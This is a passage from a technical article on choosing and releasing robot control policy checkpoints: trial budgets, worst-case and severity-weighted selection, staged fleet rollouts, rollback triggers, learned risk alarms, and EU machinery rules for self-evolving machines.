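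A-OPS also depends on its two assumptions. Poor starting estimates can make it do worse than it would with none, as happened in simulation with some alternatives to fitted Q-evaluation. Checkpoints with similar actions can also perform very differently if they differ slightly at a decisive moment, so sharing results between neighbouring checkpoints could have been misleading for the balancing humanoid. The method also relies on separate safety controls to end a dangerous rollout. It then records a low reward and becomes less likely to run that policy again, but only after the robot has done something dangerous.

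### When there are only a few trials a day

Most teams can't run 1,000 attempts. At the REAL-I challenge, the ICRA 2026 competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs*, teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid and could test them only a few times a day. The tasks in the final were turning metal parts face up, passing a bottle from one hand to the other, and scanning parcels.

The two leading teams chose their checkpoints without comparing them on the robot. RCL-Lab used the last checkpoint saved in each run. NUS-CLEAR removed the shortest 5% and longest 5% of the new demonstrations from training, because these often contained mistakes or hesitation. It then deployed the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on the removed demonstrations. NUS-CLEAR finished with 71.0 points out of 100 and RCL-Lab with 69.1. The result suggests that the last checkpoint is a reasonable default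 when nobody can test the alternatives. It doesn't show which selection rule was better, because the teams also used different pretrained models and treated their data differently.

The test site mattered too. The final used the same tasks and type of robot as the previous stage, with small differences in lighting, calibration and table layout. NUS-CLEAR found that its checkpoint from the previous stage did substantially worse in the final than versions trained further on about a hundred demonstrations from the new site. A ranking from the lab may therefore not hold at a customer's site, and a team that can run only a few trials should run them where the robot will work.

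The published scores are consistent with this. Among the six teams in the results table, the rank correlation with the final was −0.77 for the simulation stage and 0.43 for the earlier real-robot stage. Nobody could have picked the winner from the simulation scores. However, these figures are weak evidence about simulators in general, because there were only six teams, the simulated tasks were different, and the teams kept training between stages.

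The judges also gave partial credit. On the bottle task, a team earned 3 points for grasping the bottle, 6 for the handover and 6 for placing it on the conveyor. With so few attempts, partial scores are much more useful than a single success or failure for deciding what to fix.

A dozen trials can still be enough to avoid a bad choice. Suppose a team gives two checkpoints six trials each and compares their successes:

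| True success rates | Better one scores higher | Tie | Worse one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| 80% and 70% | 53% | 25% | 23% |

Running six trials on each of two checkpoints will usually show if one is much worse, but it helps little in choosing between two good ones. A team with a dozen trials should therefore test its default checkpoint against one serious alternative, and switch only if the alternative performs clearly better.

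### Mean, worst case or severity

Average success rate doesn't distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one with the same average. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) ranks checkpoints by their worst episode instead. While training simulated robots, its algorithm holds each policy fixed for several episodes and saves it as the new best checkpoint if its lowest score beats the previous best checkpoint's lowest score. This penalises unstable policies even when there are only a few trials. It also needs fewer trials, because the algorithm can abandon a candidate as soon as one episode falls below the score to beat.

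The rule suits their tasks, which are scored on something like how far the robot walked. If a trial can only succeed or fail, a single failure drops the minimum to zero, so a checkpoint passes only if it never fails. In ten trials, a checkpoint with a true success rate of 90% would pass only 35% of the time.

Looking for the worst start position is more useful when outcomes are yes-or-no. Suppose two checkpoints both succeed 80% of the time. One always fails from two of the ten start positions, while the other fails one time in five from any of them. If the robot can put the object back and try again, and the attempts are independent, the second checkpoint will succeed within two attempts 96% of the time, while the first will stay at 80%.

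The type of failure can matter more than either measure. Suppose checkpoint A has 85 successes in 100 trials, 10 ordinary failures and 5 in which it breaks something. Checkpoint B has 80 successes, 19 ordinary failures and 1 breakage. If an ordinary failure counts as 1 unit of harm and a breakage as c units, A's total is 10 + 5c and B's is 19 + c. B is the better choice if a breakage is more than 2.25 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

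A team that can agree on such costs should write them down before testing and choose the checkpoint with the lowest total. If it can't agree, it can set a limit for each serious failure, as with simulated trials. Some failures, such as hitting a person, have no acceptable rate, and a few dozen trials can't rule them out, so the robot needs physical safeguards against them whichever checkpoint it runs.

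### From 20 checkpoints to one

This example uses invented results. A team has 20 checkpoints of a policy that puts a cup in a rack next to other cups. Knocking over another cup is a serious failure. Each trial uses one minute of robot time, with 20 seconds for the attempt and 40 for the reset. A second person, who doesn't know which checkpoint ran, labels each video in 30 seconds. Every session starts with 30 minutes of setup.

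The team picks six candidates using the offline scores and the hands-off blocks from training, and includes the last checkpoint as the default. It then writes this rule:

- **Screening:** run each candidate once from each of ten start positions. Drop any with two or more serious failures, then keep the three with the most successes.
- **Comparison:** run those three another 40 times each, four times from each position. Over all 50 trials, drop any with more than two serious failures and choose the one with the most successes.
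- **Confirmation:** run the winner 60 more times from 20 new positions, and report only these trials.

| Checkpoint | Successes in 10 | Serious failures in 10 | Successes in 50 | Serious failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0 | | |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 15 | 9 | 1 | 42 | 5 |
| 17 | 6 | 0 | | |
| 20 (last) | 7 | 2 | | |

The team drops the last checkpoint in screening because it knocked over two cups. This could be bad luck, since a checkpoint that knocks over a cup in 5% of trials would fail screening about one time in 12. The team accepts that risk because it has other candidates.

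Checkpoint 15 has the most successes, but its five serious failures exceed the limit. If checkpoints 12 and 15 knocked over cups equally often, a split as uneven as five to zero would happen about one time in 18, so the difference is probably real. The team chooses checkpoint 12. Its 40 successes are too close to checkpoint 9's 36 to prove that it is better, but if the two are nearly equal, choosing the worse one would do little harm.

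In the confirmation trials, checkpoint 12 succeeds 45 times out of 60 and knocks over no cups. The team reports this 75% success rate, with a 95% interval from 63% to 84%, rather than the 80% from the comparison. The true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 5%.

| Step | Trials | Robot hours | Person hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting six of 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing the rule and the schedule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
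| Screening | 60 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Comparison | 120 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Confirmation | 60 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **240** | **5.5** | **10.5** |

Testing all 20 checkpoints 50 times each and then confirming the winner would take 1,060 trials. With four sessions, that is nearly 20 robot hours and about 30 person hours, roughly three times as much work as the shorter plan. However, the shorter plan could miss a better checkpoint among the 14 it never runs. The team can check for this by adding one of those 14, picked at random, to the screening round, which takes another ten minutes of robot time. If it beats most of the shortlisted checkpoints, the team should widen the shortlist before the comparison.

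## Releasing a checkpoint, updating it and rolling back

After a checkpoint passes its confirmation trials, the team can load it onto the robot and stop training. But some developers want their robots to keep learning from the work they do. Every update then produces a new checkpoint, and the team has to choose again between a candidate with a few hours of testing and a policy that already works. A mistake also does more harm than it did in the lab, because the update may reach every robot in the fleet.

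### An office fleet with a written rule

Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, described an early system of this kind. Their 23 robots visited 30 waste stations in three office buildings and moved misplaced items to the right bin. Another 20 robots practised at similar stations in what the team called robot classrooms. In the classrooms, each update worked as follows:

1. The robots collected data for several days with the current policy.
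2. People looked at images from every rollout and marked whether the robot had sorted an object. Those labels were the reward.
3. The team trained a new policy on all the data so far. It scored the saved checkpoints on held-out data with OPC, a measure closely related to SoftOPC, and took the best one, typically from between 300,000 and 500,000 training steps.
4. The new policy took over data collection only if it performed better than the old one.

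Operators occasionally reshuffled the waste, and software halted the arm when the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons.

The final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects in nine test scenarios. In a similar scene set up in each office building, the success rate was 93%, almost the same as in the classrooms. Real office waste was harder to sort. In two quiet periods during the pandemic, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52%, but after more people returned, the reduction was only 39%. The policy hadn't necessarily got worse, because the bins then held a much wider range of objects, including some too large for the gripper. The result shows that an update can pass its tests and still meet conditions that the tests didn't cover.

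### Physical Intelligence: when two measures disagree

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model with the RECAP method. Human raters judged each rollout on several aspects of quality, and the team combined their answers into one success label. The robot worked alone in some rollouts, while in others an expert operator watched and could take over.

A separate network learned from the labels to predict how many steps remained until success. The team used it to mark each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on how much it improved the robot's prospects, and always marked human corrections as positive. They trained the policy on all the actions and their marks, then ran the robot with the mark set to positive.

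The robot improved most at folding varied laundry and making espresso. Including data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence made all of these measurements itself.

The robots also assembled cardboard boxes for a factory, over two rounds of training. After the first round, the success rate had risen but the number of boxes per hour had fallen. The second round doubled the original hourly output. A team's decision to release the first update would therefore have depended on which of the two measures it used. The paper gives no rule for accepting an update or for choosing a checkpoint within a round.

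The data collected with the first update would still have been usable if the update had been rejected. Amin and colleagues start every round from the same pretrained model and train on all the data collected for the task, which they found useful for avoiding drift. A team that works this way can put the older policy back on the robots and still train on the rejected policy's rollouts.

### Humanoid: keeping the old policy running

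The London company Humanoid announced its own system in mid-2026. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes round-the-clock reinforcement learning on real two-armed robots, with a reward for success and penalties for errors such as a bad grasp. If the force at the wrist exceeds a limit, the robot stops and retraces its last movements.

Humanoid runs a frozen copy of an earlier policy in about 10% of rollouts for comparison. In one run, the mean reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much. The conditions had become easier, and training had not improved the policy. The waste fleet's office figures had no such comparison, so they don't distinguish changes in the policy from changes in the waste.

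Humanoid reports these gains, each from three to five days of robot time:

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings to a conveyor | Rings per hour | 291 | 412 |
| Handing a bottle to a person | Success rate | 80% | 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | Success rate | 77.6% | 98.9% |

No outside group has yet confirmed these company claims. The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) covers the announcement but is not an independent test. Humanoid says it used an automatic signal to judge success at picking up rings. It doesn't say who or what judged success on the other two tasks, or how it selected the checkpoints it reports.

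The company's target is 99.9% success. At the reported speed of 279 totes an hour, a 98.9% success rate means about three failures an hour, while the target allows one every three and a half hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets the target would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or nearly 11 hours of continuous work.

Learning at customers' sites is still a plan. Humanoid intends to treat each rescue by a supervisor as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid. Collecting that signal requires nothing extra, but it covers only the failures that a supervisor notices, so training could again favour mistakes that are hard to see.

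Other groups have tried larger fleets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 robots, with occasional human takeovers, and report an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots, with operators labelling each outcome and resetting the scene. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The final trials used two robots that had supplied no training data. This is good practice for any fleet, because an update may work better on the robots that supplied its training data than on others.

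### A release procedure

None of these systems comes with a complete public procedure for releasing an update to working robots. A team could use this one:

1. List the conditions that matter, such as each type of object, each site and the night shift, and set the largest acceptable loss in each.
2. Test the update against the current policy in every condition, with the rules for hardware trials already described.
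3. Release the update to a small trial group, perhaps two robots out of twenty, at more than one site. On those robots, choose at random which policy handles each job.
4. Extend the release in stages if the update stays within its limits.
5. Keep the previous checkpoint on every robot, and practise switching back before the release.

In step 3, it is best to split the rollouts evenly between the two policies. Humanoid's 10% share is enough to notice drift, but it makes the estimated difference between the policies about 1.7 times as uncertain as it would be if the same number of rollouts were split evenly.

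For step 2, it isn't enough that a test finds no significant difference, since small tests often miss real ones. The team needs positive evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin m. With n trials of each policy and observed success rates a for the update and b for the current policy, the update passes if

a − b − 1.645 √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n) > −m.

The left side is a lower limit for the true difference, so an update that is worse by m or more will pass only about 5% of the time.

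This takes many trials. If both policies succeed 90% of the time and the margin m is 10 percentage points, the update has an 80% chance of passing with about 110 trials of each policy. With a margin of 5 points, the same chance requires about 450 trials of each. Requiring a pass in every condition also makes it more likely that a good update fails by chance. With five conditions and an 80% chance of passing each, an update as good as the current policy will pass all five about a third of the time.

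Serious failures still need their own limits, as in the earlier hardware trials.

### A better average and a worse robot

Suppose a shop robot hands items to customers. The team has trained an update mostly on bottles and tests the old and updated policies 200 times on each type of item, with a margin of 10 points. The results are invented.

| Item | Share of orders | Current policy | Update | Lower limit for the change |
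|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 70% | 85% | 97% | +7 points |
| Cans | 20% | 90% | 91% | −4 points |
| Bags | 10% | 90% | 72% | −24 points |
| **All orders** | **100%** | **86.5%** | **93.3%** | |

The update raises the overall success rate by almost seven percentage points, but it fails on bags nearly three times as often as the current policy. This could easily go unnoticed in ordinary service data, because 200 orders would include only about 20 bags, with two failures expected from the current policy and five or six from the update.

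The overall gain also depends on what customers order. If bags grew to 40% of orders and bottles fell to 50%, the current policy would succeed 87.5% of the time and the update 86.4%.

Under the written rule, the team rejects the update, adds rollouts with bags to the training data and tries again. It could also use the update for bottles and cans and the current policy for bags, which would give an overall success rate of 95.1% if the robot always recognised a bag. The team would need to test that recognition separately. Humanoid's policy practised only on bottles, but its hourly output also rose by 40% on cans and 13% on bags, so narrow training doesn't always harm performance on other items, though the team can find out only by testing the items it left out of training.

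### When to roll back

The team should write the triggers for a rollback before the release, when nobody has a reason to defend the update. For a condition in which the current policy fails 10% of the time, they might be:

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| The update causes a serious failure | Stop every robot running it and restore the previous checkpoint |
| The update fails 18 or more times in 100 rollouts, and the current policy still fails about 10% of the time | Restore the previous checkpoint |
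| Both policies fail much more often than before | Pause the release and look for a cause at the site |
| A robot is running an unapproved version | Take it out of service until someone has corrected it |

The update would fail at least 18 times in 100 rollouts only about 1% of the time if its true failure rate were still 10%, but about 73% of the time if the rate had doubled to 20%. The third row is the reason to keep the current policy running alongside the update. If a new lamp or a worn gripper has made both policies worse, rolling back won't help.

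Anyone supervising the robots should be able to start a rollback without asking for permission. Restarting the release should require approval from one named person, after someone has explained the failure.

A rollback has to restore the settings as well as the policy. Humanoid speeds up its robots in steps during training, and found that the original policy performed very poorly at 1.5 times its normal speed. An engineer who restored that policy without resetting the speed could end up with a robot that performs worse than either version. The team should save each checkpoint with its speed, camera calibration, software version and alarm thresholds.

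Large fleets also need a record of which version produced each rollout. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots could run different versions of the policy at the same time. During the 96-robot run, some local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. A robot that was offline during a rollback must not return with the withdrawn version. The training system also has to stop sending out updates, or it may replace the restored checkpoint within hours.

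### Alarms while the robot runs

Release tests reduce failures, but some will still happen, and a detector can sometimes warn a person in time. The simplest detectors measure force, as on Humanoid's robots and in the waste fleet. They catch hard collisions but not a robot that gently opens the wrong drawer.

Learned detectors try to predict trouble earlier. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, describe a system for warehouse robots in which a world model imagines several possible futures before the robot moves. Another network, trained on recordings from working robots, estimates the progress in each future, the risk of a failure such as crushing or scraping an item, and the chance of completing the task. Each future then gets the score

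progress − λ × risk + β × chance of completion

where λ and β are weights, and the robot follows the plan with the highest score. This ranking always picks a plan, even if all of them are dangerous. To turn the risk estimate into an alarm, a team would have to add a threshold above which the robot pauses and calls someone.

One way to set the threshold is to record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful rollouts and take the fifth-highest of those scores. A new successful rollout will then exceed the threshold with a probability of 5%, provided that the policy and the conditions stay the same. An update changes the policy, so the team has to set the threshold again with each release.

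This controls false alarms but not misses, the failures that trigger no alarm in time. Measuring the miss rate requires recorded failures of each kind. Both rates matter. In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day and fails in 2% of them. Its detector misses 20% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successes. Each day there are 16 correct alarms, 49 false ones and 4 missed failures, so about one alarm in four is real. If an update cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, only about one in 13 is real, and the person answering the alarms has more reason to dismiss them.

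An alarm should therefore put the robot in a safe state first, whether or not anyone responds. A robot holding a full cup, for example, may need to stay still instead of letting go. The person then looks at the scene as well as the risk score, and decides whether to let the robot resume, take over or remove it from service. They also record whether the alarm was correct. Those records and a random sample of rollouts that triggered no alarm let the team estimate the rates of false and missed alarms for the policy now in service.

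### What EU law will require

Some of this record-keeping will become a legal duty in the European Union. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, and its safety requirements cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
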